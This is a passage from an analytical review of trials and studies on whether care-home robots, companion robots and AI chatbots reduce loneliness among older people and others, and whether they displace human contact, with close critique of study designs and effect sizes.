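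Inoue and colleagues tested the robot seal PARO in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff placed it on a table in the common room, announced "PARO is here", and otherwise stayed out of the interaction for an hour. Some homes did this once a week and others three times. After a month, the burden that residents' symptoms placed on staff had fallen from 5.8 to 3.0 points in the homes with three weekly sessions and risen slightly, from 9.5 to 10.0, in those with one.

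The homes with more sessions started with much lower scores, and there were only six homes, so the difference may not be due to PARO. The pandemic also ended the trial early, with 85 participants instead of the planned 147. Even if the effect is real, it may or may not have given residents more human contact. The burden score measures how distressing carers find symptoms such as agitation and anxiety, not whether they used the quieter hour to sit with someone else or catch up on paperwork.

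Bradwell and colleagues come closer to showing what happens when homes make their own decisions about robot pets. The disruption that residents' symptoms caused staff fell slightly in homes with the pets, by 1.2 points on a 50-point scale, and barely changed in the other homes. Staff most often used a pet to entertain residents or to calm those who were anxious or agitated. The disruption score could improve whether a carer used the pet to start a conversation or handed it over and left, so it doesn't show whether the pets increased human contact.

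Interviews contain hints that robots can both supplement and displace human contact. Some therapists told researchers that using PARO, a robotic seal, had deepened their relationships with individual residents. In the home that Chang and Šabanović studied, nurses began borrowing the seal to comfort anxious people. Staff elsewhere recommended it for very lonely residents who did not join in activities. This could be kind to residents who dislike groups, but it could also lead staff to stop inviting them.

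Even a small change in staff habits could cancel out what residents gain. Suppose a carer used to chat with the residents at one table for ten minutes each afternoon. If PARO takes the place of that chat three times a week while she does the laundry, the residents lose half an hour of her company every week. The trial would still record a success if the residents were calmer and the carer less tired.

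## Do robots and talking devices help older people who live alone?

PARO can start a conversation in a care home because other people are sitting round the table. A device for someone who lives alone has to help in other ways, either by talking with them or by connecting them to somebody else, for example by placing a call, passing on a message or alerting a carer. Many products do both, and most studies report only whether users felt better, so it is often unclear which function helped.

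Living alone is also not the same as being isolated. Several of these studies recruited people who already had a fair amount of company.

### The Tokyo trial

The strongest evidence comes from Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025). They recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo, and randomly assigned them to four weeks with a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, or to no robot. The recruitment flyers invited people to chat with a robot and did not stress loneliness. The researchers excluded anyone with a cognitive or physical impairment. The 68 people who completed the trial had an average age of 82, and 94% were women.

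| Outcome | With the robot | Without the robot | Difference in change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, 20 to 80 | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being, 0 to 25 | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression, 0 to 24 | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
| Frequency of laughter, 1 to 8 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.2 → 5.2 | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
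| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

The robot reduced loneliness by 3.1 points on the 20-item UCLA scale, or a little under 0.3 standard deviations. This is equivalent to each person moving one step on about three of the questions. The reduction was less than half the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had taken as meaningful when they planned the trial. Well-being also improved. Depression fell and laughter increased, but by amounts that could be due to chance, and there was no sign of a change in people's health, their confidence in managing it or their trust in others.

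Participants knew whether they had a robot, and staff from the company that installed it handed out the questionnaires. Both could have made the answers more favourable. The comparison group received nothing, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of taking part in something new.

Participants had about 37 contacts a month at the start, counting meetings and phone calls with friends, neighbours and relatives. The average participant was lonely but, with more than one contact a day, not very isolated, although the numbers varied widely between participants. Contact barely changed in either group, which suggests that the robot supplemented human contact. But the trial had so few participants that it could have missed a gain or loss of almost two contacts a week. Murayama and Takase also write that they did not collect data on how often participants had contact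 with others, which is hard to reconcile with the results they report.

### The people behind the robot

In this trial, trained operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies. When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to an operator and read the written reply aloud. Operators worked in shifts, so a participant could get an answer at any hour, though not always from the same person. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Only the reminders, quizzes and scheduled morning and evening activities were automatic.

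Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, or about 150 over the four weeks. The trial therefore resembles the Texan programme in which students phoned older people, except that the operators communicated through a robot. The survey asked only about contact with relatives, friends and neighbours. If it had also counted the operators, it would have shown an increase in human contact. The operators did pay attention to participants, for example by replying when someone described a bad night, but participants could not phone them a month later or invite them over.

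Murayama and Takase asked participants for written comments instead of interviewing them, and sorted the comments into 42 remarks. Of these, 17 concerned emotional support, 11 mental stimulation, 9 daily routines and 5 social interaction. An 89-year-old woman had enjoyed talking with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot, and an 84-year-old had introduced it to her friends. A 90-year-old woman, who was in fact talking to a person, wrote that talking to a robot can feel mechanical but that this was more like talking to a person.

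Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to fully automated robots because people who use those describe similar experiences, but the trial cannot show this. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same robot, connecting half the robots to human operators and half to a language model, and telling participants which they had. They would also need to measure the effect of family messages separately, since a grandchild's daily greeting might help more than either an operator or a language model.

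### New York's 95% figure

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that looks something like a lamp. It starts conversations, suggests activities, gives reminders and places video calls. New York State's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ robots to older residents since 2022, and Hoodline (2026), citing AP News, reports that roughly 750 have been placed. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, credits the programme with a "95% reduction in loneliness" on its page *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024).

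That phrase is misleading. According to UTMB (2026), a Texas medical school, the company's figure is that 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely. A woman who used to feel lonely every evening and now feels lonely most evenings would count towards the 95%, but her loneliness has fallen by far less than 95%.

The New York sample was also small. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which Intuition Robotics staff co-wrote, covers 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. Fortune (2023) reported that the state had delivered more than 300 of the robots. The sample excluded people who gave up in the first month, who are the most likely to have been disappointed.

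Broadbent and colleagues describe a larger survey of users in several North American programmes. Of 278 people approached, 173 replied, and respondents had used their robots on more days than non-respondents. Among the respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. Even if none of the non-respondents had benefited, half of the 278 would still have felt less lonely and about a third better connected. However, ElliQ itself asked the questions, and people may have found it awkward to tell the robot that it hadn't helped.

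There was no control group, so nobody knows how these people would have felt without ElliQ. The New York programme also offered group events through the device, and users elsewhere needed phone support and home visits from technicians, so some may have benefited from this contact with other people. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomised trials that compare the robot with other treatments for loneliness.

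It is also unclear how isolated the participants were, because the programmes did not all collect the same information about their users. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ suited people who lived alone and did not think of themselves as socially active. UTMB is now recruiting people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks. It will study how the robot fits into their days, including what they find unhelpful, but its announcement does not mention a comparison group.

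### Hyodol, the doll that acts as a grandchild

Hyodol is a soft Korean robot shaped like a small child. It greets its owner at the door, reminds them to take their medicine and asks them to hold its hand. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved parts of South Korea. Of these, 93% lived alone, 80% were widowed, and the average age was 81. They were probably more isolated than the Tokyo participants, though the researchers did not measure how often they saw anyone.

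After about six months, average loneliness had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3 on the 20-item UCLA scale, or by 0.29 standard deviations. The number of participants at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. But participants began receiving home care visits at the same time as the robot, and they also had video sessions with psychological researchers and, in some cases, a psychiatrist. The care visits might well have made them less lonely. Among 14 people whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither loneliness nor depression clearly improved.

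Depression decreased more among people who more often started a free conversation with Hyodol. This could mean that conversation helps, or that people talk more when they are already getting better.

Older versions of Hyodol relied on recorded lines. Lee, Baek and Park (2026), in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, studied a version that used ChatGPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They analysed eight months of conversations with 12 people: four older adults, four middle-aged men and four adults with disabilities. All but one lived alone, and most had low incomes.

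Some of the older and disabled participants became modestly less lonely. Several of the middle-aged men talked to the Hyodol robot a lot, but their loneliness stayed the same or rose. The heaviest user, a man of 57, averaged about 20 exchanges a day. The men joked with the robot, complained about politics, told it they were unhappy and asked it to find them a girlfriend. Lee and colleagues suggest that closer involvement with a robot may make some people more aware of what they lack.

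That is possible, but a study of four men with no comparison group cannot establish it. Men who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the robot more often. The researchers also selected only people who talked to Hyodol regularly, so the results do not describe the typical owner. Still, the results are evidence against using hours of conversation to judge whether a companion is working.

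Few other trials have tested language-model companions with older people who live alone. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review from May 2026, lists one study of AI, which used Amazon's Alexa, and four studies of robots. One robot study tested a parrot-shaped robot that hatched from an egg and grew up, and found that its users were less lonely than a control group. Current language models converse far better than any device in these studies, so the results may underestimate both how much comfort the models can give and how easily they could replace a person.

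### Company without conversation

LOVOT, a Japanese robot on wheels, coos, blinks and flaps its arms but does not talk. Tan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, lent it for a week to five women in Singapore who lived alone. The women liked it, and several compared it to a grandchild. They also said it was less trouble than a pet.

These women were not cut off from other people. The researchers recruited them through a senior activity centre on the ground floor of their building, and two were still looking after grandchildren. Tan and colleagues interviewed them for 15 to 25 minutes and did not measure loneliness or contact with others. One woman stayed in the living room so that LOVOT would not be lonely, and felt bad about leaving it when she went out. A week is too short to tell whether her guilt would have kept her at home, but De Freitas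 expects this kind of guilt to reduce human contact.

A device can also help at times when other people are nearby but unavailable. *Like another human being in the room* describes Jack, a widower of 92 in supported accommodation. He saw his family every week and played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons, but after dinner everyone went to their rooms and he felt completely alone. Researchers gave him a smart speaker, which he used for music, games and help with crosswords. Eight weeks later he said he felt less lonely. If he used the speaker mainly in the evenings, it did not replace time with the other residents.

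### Devices that connect

A device that places calls can directly increase an older person's contact with other people, while one that only converses can do so indirectly at best. Few of these studies measured either effect.

| Device | How it can connect the user to people | What researchers recorded about contact |
|---|---|---|
| BOCCO emo, Tokyo | Carries messages from operators and family | No change in meetings and calls |
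| Alexa, United States | Audio or video calls | More perceived support; no results for calls |
| ElliQ, North America | Calls to family, friends and neighbours | 56% of survey respondents said it helped them connect |
| Hyodol, rural South Korea | Sends data to guardians and welfare centres | Nothing |
| LOVOT, Singapore | None in this study | Nothing, apart from remarks in interviews |

The best hint that calls matter comes from a study of Alexa. In *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited 34 people aged 50 to 98 who lived alone in American independent-living facilities. Each used an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day for 12 weeks, following a routine of greetings, music, jokes, games, meditation and calls to people they already knew. Some of the devices had screens and others were audio-only.

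Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4, or four points on the usual 20-to-80 range. The typical fall was 0.45 among people whose Alexa device had a screen and 0.15 among those whose device did not. Perceived support also rose more among people with screens. The study had no group without a device, but comparing the two versions is still useful because both groups had Alexa to talk to.

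Jones and colleagues explain the difference mainly by a theory of learning that says people take in more when they can see as well as hear. A simpler explanation is that a screen lets people see their relatives. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a man in his sixties who, during the study, video-called his niece and found her driving a combine harvester. He had not seen her for a long time, and Jones recalls that his face lit up.

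The researchers could have tested this explanation, since they logged every command and had a category for phone calls. They report that music was the most common activity, but not how many calls each group made or whether people who called more became less lonely. They also assigned whole facilities to one version or the other, so differences between the facilities could explain the result. Participants lived among other older people, so the results may not apply to someone in an isolated house.

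Devices can also call for help in an emergency. Fortune describes a New York widow who fell in her television room. ElliQ heard her call out, then rang her neighbour and her daughter in another state. For a person who lives alone, this may matter more than small talk with the device, even if loneliness scales don't measure it.

CareCall, a service from the South Korean internet company Naver, uses a language model to telephone socially isolated adults to chat and check on them, while staff monitor the calls. The service needs no new device, so it could reach people like those in the Hong Kong phone trial, who had no internet at home. In 2023, Eunkyung Jo and colleagues drew on focus groups and interviews with 34 people, including users, staff and developers. They found that the calls helped with loneliness and reduced the workload of public health staff. The study had no comparison group,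 so it cannot show whether users ended up with more human contact or less.

### Giving up, growing bored and losing the device

Only 5 of the 73 people in the Tokyo trial dropped out, but participants had the robot for just four weeks. A larger share gave up the robot in a longer study of Hyodol. For *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) gave the older, scripted version to 41 people in the north-eastern United States. Six returned it within a week, mostly because they were too busy for it. After four months, the researchers let the other 35 keep the robot free of charge, but 11 gave it back. In all, about four in ten returned it.

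People who gave the Hyodol robot back after four months most often complained about the noise. It would start talking without warning, sometimes over the television. Others had tired of its recorded phrases. One said she had adored it at first, "But it repeats the same words. Then I realize it's a robot." A robot that used a language model would repeat itself less, but it might be just as intrusive. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites research in which people found it rude or patronising when robots spoke unprompted.

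The people who kept Hyodol tended to have less family contact. Thirteen of the 24 keepers were in touch with their adult children once every six months or less, compared with none of the 11 who returned it. This suggests that companion devices appeal most to people with little human contact, although five keepers heard from a child every day and nine lived with someone. Both groups' loneliness scores were low at the start and changed little.

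Once people grow attached to a device, losing it may hurt. After only a week with LOVOT, some of the women in Singapore said they would miss it. Intuition Robotics rents ElliQ, and in the programmes that Broadbent and colleagues describe, the users paid nothing themselves. An older woman could therefore lose a robot she had lived with for two years if the agency paying for it cut its budget.

None of these studies measured loneliness again after taking a device away. In Tokyo, participants filled in the final questionnaire when staff came to collect the robot. A follow-up a month later would show whether loneliness had returned to its old level or risen above it. It should also measure contact with other people, because a man who rang his brother less often while he had a robot might go back to ringing as often as before, or he might have lost the habit.

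### Whether relatives and services step back

Sharkey and Sharkey feared that families would visit less once a robot was keeping an older relative company. The only direct evidence is from the Tokyo trial, which found no drop in contact with family or friends. But families are unlikely to change their visiting habits during a four-week trial, especially when they know the robot will be returned. The risk is greater after a year, when everyone has got used to the robot.

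Some families responded to a robot by becoming more involved. One of the Korean American participants filmed herself playing with Hyodol and sent the videos to relatives who lived far away, and they gave the robot the family name. A married couple in the same study, who had struggled to talk to each other, began taking walks in the park with Hyodol in the husband's backpack. But other participants said Hyodol was better than relatives who did not call or visit regularly. Those relatives had apparently withdrawn before the robot arrived, though families may also feel less need to call or visit when a parent seems happier.

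Monitoring could lead families to contact an older relative more often or less. Hyodol asks about meals, sleep, pain and medicine, and guardians can see the information in an app. A daughter who learns that her mother has skipped two meals may ring at once. If the app shows every evening that all is well, she may stop ringing to check. Jung and colleagues do not report how often guardians rang or visited before and after Hyodol arrived.

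Public services face the same choice on a larger scale. Lee, Baek and Park note that the South Korean government subsidises digital technology in elder care partly because there are too few workers. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* used Hyodol's records to identify people who might need help from a local health centre. The system found most of those at risk but also flagged many who were not. A centre that follows up each flag with a visit would give isolated people more human contact, including some who are not depressed. If it instead stops routine visits to people the system doesn't flag, those who are lonely but not depressed could lose one of their few regular visitors.

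## Does relief from a chatbot last?

The studies of BOCCO emo and Hyodol also involved people who wrote the robot's replies or visited its owner. Chatbot trials are simpler because participants usually have only a screen and a language model. In four sets of experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot for between 15 minutes and four weeks. People felt less lonely right after a chat, but the longer trials found little sign of lasting change.

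The relief may wear off. But the researchers also compared the chatbots with different things, asked about loneliness at different times and recruited different kinds of people, and those differences could produce much the same pattern.

### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran several experiments with people from online survey panels. In one, participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, with another participant, on YouTube, or alone without a device. Before and after, they rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point version of the three-item UCLA scale.

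| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before and after | Change | Chatbot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 → 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Texting another participant | 46 | 38.4 → 31.3 | −7.1 | none |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 → 28.8 | −3.1 | 3.7 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 58 | 41.2 → 46.1 | +4.9 | 11.7 |

The chat's apparent benefit is 11.7 points, 3.7 points or zero, depending on what it is compared with. Much of the largest figure comes from the comparison group, who sat alone without a phone and became lonelier. Isolated people would more likely spend an evening watching something, so YouTube is the more realistic comparison, and the chatbot's advantage over it is small, at 3.7 points. De Freitas and colleagues rank the chatbot above YouTube because the fall in loneliness was statistically significant after chatting but narrowly missed significance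 after YouTube. With 54 and 37 people in the two groups, a 3.7-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

The chatbot did about as well as a person, but the person was a stranger whom the researchers were also paying to chat for 15 minutes. Groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a fairly large difference between the two.

The researchers told another group that Jessie was human. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 who believed it. The researchers left out the majority who did not, so the believers may have been unusually trusting or had unusually good conversations. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 recruits because of a confusing comprehension question, although the results held when they included those people.

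### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mainly to *feeling heard*, the sense that someone understands your thoughts and feelings and receives them with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. One was a caring companion. Another was an assistant that would help with any topic but stayed formal and unemotional. The third would only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar.

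Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not clearly change with the restricted chatbot. Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The average score was 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the restricted chatbot. These ratings accounted for more of the difference in relief than ratings of how competently the chatbot conversed.

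The researchers could attribute the difference to how the chatbots talked, because the underlying model was the same. They could not attribute it to feeling heard alone, because their instructions changed the chatbot's name, warmth and willingness to chat all at once. Participants also rated the chatbot and their loneliness in the same sitting, so someone whose mood had lifted may have rated Jessie more generously. A better test would compare chatbots that are equally friendly and talkative but differ in how well they take in what the user says. A UK trial that varied a model's warmth comes somewhat closer.

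Asking people about loneliness before a chat might also have prompted them to report an improvement afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran a version with 713 people that asked only at the end. Average loneliness was 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the restricted chatbot, so the opening questions did not cause the effect.

Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't provide the "sense of being known by another person", and so creates no meaningful connection. He and De Freitas could both be right, because people can feel heard without feeling known. The 20-item UCLA scale covers both experiences. A nightly chat might well change a man's answer to "I have nobody to talk to", but it's less likely to change his answer to "No one really knows me well".

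### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues tested over seven days whether the benefits of talking to a chatbot build up, with each conversation leaving people a little less lonely than the one before. After every ten messages, the chatbot Jessie summarised information about the user for use in later chats. 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes every day, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions once a day.

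Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and 30.7 after it. People felt less lonely after every session, with the sharpest drop on the first day. But most of that relief must have faded by the next day, because the gap between the before and after scores stayed large.

Loneliness also fell over the week among people who never used the chatbot. Between the second day and the fifth, their average score fell four points, from 37.1 to 33.1. The chatbot group's average after each session also fell four points over those days, from 32.9 to 28.9. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a daily check-in may have felt caring, even if it was only a questionnaire. Without the comparison group, they could easily have credited the chatbot with the decline in its users' loneliness.

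The comparison group also answered questions every day, so that alone can't explain the result. But its members finished in under a minute and a half, so spending a quarter of an hour on something pleasant could still explain it. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. De Freitas himself describes the relief as "acute rather than durable" in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

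### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether two weeks of chatting would leave people less lonely afterwards. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted another first-year student they did not know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on the fifteenth day.

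The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, to be an ideal supportive friend. It listened, acknowledged feelings, responded enthusiastically to good news, asked follow-up questions and used emojis. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%, compared with about 2% for students who talked to Sam, the chatbot. Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. In the short term, though, students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. Li called Sam a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better —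 an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*.

De Freitas reports that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than journaling did when people answered immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues found no such advantage the day after two weeks of chats. The studies used different chatbots and journaling tasks, but the results are what we would expect if the benefit fades within hours.

However, each group had only about 100 students, so the trial could easily have missed a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly the benefit people get from doing psychological exercises alone on a screen. The result makes a large lasting benefit unlikely, at least for these students, but a small one is still possible.

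The trial also bears on the question that the Texan phone calls left open, whether being heard is enough or people need someone who cares. A language model rated about 2,000 of the daily conversations for the researchers and scored Sam higher than the human partners for both empathy and engagement. If sympathetic words were enough, Sam should have helped students more than the human partners did. But the students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li thinks this is what was missing, since people who only receive support never get to feel that they matter to someone. However, the model rated Sam's words, and students may have felt less heard than those words would suggest.

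A fellow student can also offer more than conversation, such as an invitation to a game night. After the two-week texting trial, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. Li told Hepburn that 33% of the human pairs carried on, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the journal writers. About a third of the pairs also exchanged contact details, so each of those students came away with someone new to contact.

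De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have made them trust each other more. He also says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania built in a memory and that Sam could bring up a barbecue from three days before. This largely answers the second objection, although it is unclear how reliably Sam remembered. The laboratory meeting could explain part of the human partners' advantage over Sam, but not why talking to Sam did no better than writing one sentence in a journal.

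### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, a commercial companion, instead of one built for research. De Freitas cites this 21-day trial when he discusses whether companions give people confidence. The researchers assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The analysis covers the 155 who completed the trial, who did their assigned activity more than six days a week.

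The chatbot and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about friendships, family relationships, belonging to a community and similar matters. Word games are a demanding comparison because they fill the same ten minutes with typing, small rewards and something new each day. If any absorbing daily habit makes people slightly less lonely, the games would have done so too, and the trial would show no difference. The trial was also small, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

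One result goes against Bloom's worry that comfort from a chatbot dulls the wish for company. After one week and again after two, Replika users were more likely than the word-game players to say that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. Their average was about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Because the researchers tested several measures at several times, one passing difference is only weak evidence. It also doesn't show that the Replika users had more company.

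Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that isn't human. They asked whether participants thought Replika could feel love or pain, plan its actions or be aware of itself. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike also tended to say it had affected their social interactions and relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano infer from this that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, and that anthropomorphising it then affects how they deal with other people.

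This is weaker evidence than the comparison with word games, because nobody randomly assigned people to see Replika as humanlike. Someone who enjoys the app may rate both its apparent mind and its effect on her friendships highly. Players who attributed more of a mind to Wordle and the other games also reported a larger social effect (a correlation of 0.33), though seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to have changed their family lives. People who anthropomorphised Replika also didn't score differently on the social health questions, where a real improvement in their relationships should have appeared.

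Replika was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who replied had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. But people paid to try a companion may be quite different from those who download one because they want it.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

The largest and longest of these trials came from the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

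An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between some of these conditions. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these choices matter little at that level of use.

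People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. They were lonelier and socialised less. The associations were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06 in Guingrich and Graziano's summary of the March version.

This second result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Suppose a woman's flatmate moves out in the second week. Her evenings are now empty, so she talks to ChatGPT for half an hour instead of five minutes, and by the end of the month she is lonelier and has seen fewer people. The data would look the same if the longer conversations had caused her loneliness. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not help, because the flatmate left later. To test whether longer conversations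 cause loneliness, researchers would have to assign their length, for example by asking some people to stop at five minutes and others to continue for 40.

In its summary of the research, OpenAI calls the link between longer use and worse outcomes a correlation and "not causal" (OpenAI). Fang has warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms users, according to MIT Media Lab.

In De Freitas's week-long study, participants who sent Jessie more messages had slightly larger falls in loneliness during a session. This finding is compatible with the correlation above, though the two appear to conflict. Someone may get more relief from a long chat than from a short one and still be lonelier over the month, just as people who take more painkillers may get more relief from them and also be in more pain.

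OpenAI also reports that people who saw the AI as a friend who could fit into their personal life were more likely to experience negative effects. But in the Replika trial, the people who found the chatbot most humanlike described its effects as helpful. The findings may differ because the researchers asked different questions. A user can believe that a chatbot has improved her friendships while becoming more dependent on it.

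Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues cannot tell whether using it made people more lonely, less lonely or neither. If it had helped or harmed all nine groups equally, the comparison between groups would still have shown no difference. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary of the early version, participants on average became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Critics of AI companions predict this pattern, but it could as easily reflect the time of year, or the soothing effect of regular questionnaires that De Freitas and colleagues suspected in their own comparison group.

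### How one effect can produce different results

| Trial | Chatbot use | Comparison | When people rated their loneliness | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes, once | A person, YouTube or nothing | Minutes later | Fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day, 7 days | Daily questions only | Just before and after each chat | Fell after each chat; no build-up |
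| Li and colleagues | Daily texts, 14 days | A fellow student or a journal | The day after the two weeks | No better than a journal; fell with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day, 21 days | Word games | Days 1, 7, 14 and 21 | No clear difference |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day, 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Over the four weeks | No difference between conditions |

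A chatbot with the same effect on everyone could produce all of these results. Suppose a chat lowers a person's loneliness score by six points for an hour and has no effect after that. Suppose also that everyone's score falls gradually from 37 to 33 over two weeks, with or without a chatbot, because new surroundings become familiar.

If researchers measure right after the last chat, the chatbot group will score 27 and a group that only answered questions will score 33, so the chatbot will appear to lower scores by six points. If they measure the next day, both groups will score 33 and the chatbot will appear to have no effect. If they compare it with two weeks of texting with a student, and texting lowers scores by three points more than only answering questions does, the chatbot group will score three points worse. If they have no comparison group, they will see scores fall from 37 to 33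 and may credit the chatbot with a four-point drop it did not cause.

The wording of the questions can have a similar effect. De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, which a pleasant conversation can change in minutes. Guingrich and Graziano's questionnaire included statements such as "It is difficult for me to make friends" and "I am no longer close to anyone". A chatbot could cheer someone up every night without changing their answers to those.

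Participants who already have plenty of company have less to gain. Ten minutes with Replika adds little to the week of a man who lives with his wife and talks to colleagues all day, but it might be most of the conversation a housebound widow has.

The trials provide better evidence for relief that lasts minutes or hours than for relief that lasts weeks. The strongest evidence for this difference comes from within two of the studies. People in the week-long trial returned each day with most of their loneliness back, and Sam's students felt better after chatting but did not become less lonely over the fortnight. The evidence against any lasting benefit is weaker because it comes from two fairly small trials, each of which compared the chatbot with a task that might itself help. None of these trials is long enough to show what happens when people use a chatbot for years, although surveys have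 followed regular users for twelve months.

How a chatbot compares with a person may also depend on how long the contact lasts. A stranger did no better than a chatbot over 15 minutes, but a fellow student did better over two weeks. Other differences between the studies could explain this. But much of what a person offers may also take time to develop, as the two remember things about each other, help with a problem or suggest meeting.

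### How few participants were isolated

None of the four research teams selected participants for having little human contact. De Freitas and colleagues recruited from general online panels, and their participants' average loneliness was usually between 30 and 40 on a 100-point scale. In the Replika trial, at least 62% of participants were married, living with a partner or dating. According to Petrova, most of the students in Canada were not severely lonely at the start. They also lived among thousands of people their own age.

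Dunn was cautious about applying her result more widely. UBC Psychology quotes her as saying that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that "AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people", for example in old age.

Sam did less well than a partner the researchers had supplied, and nobody is likely to offer one to a housebound woman of 85. An hour's relief every evening could be worth having for her, even if it brings no lasting improvement.

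But a chatbot's limits might also matter more to isolated people. Students with Sam still had lectures, flatmates and chances to make friends, so they lost little if the chatbot did not lead them to anyone. Someone who has only the chatbot depends on it for far more, including help in reaching other people, and these trials hardly tested whether a chatbot can give that help.

Guingrich and Graziano came closest to asking whether vulnerable people respond differently. They compared 31 Replika users who generally scored worse on measures of loneliness, self-esteem and mental health with the other 47. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought Replika had affected their social lives. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference, and it did not measure how much company people had.

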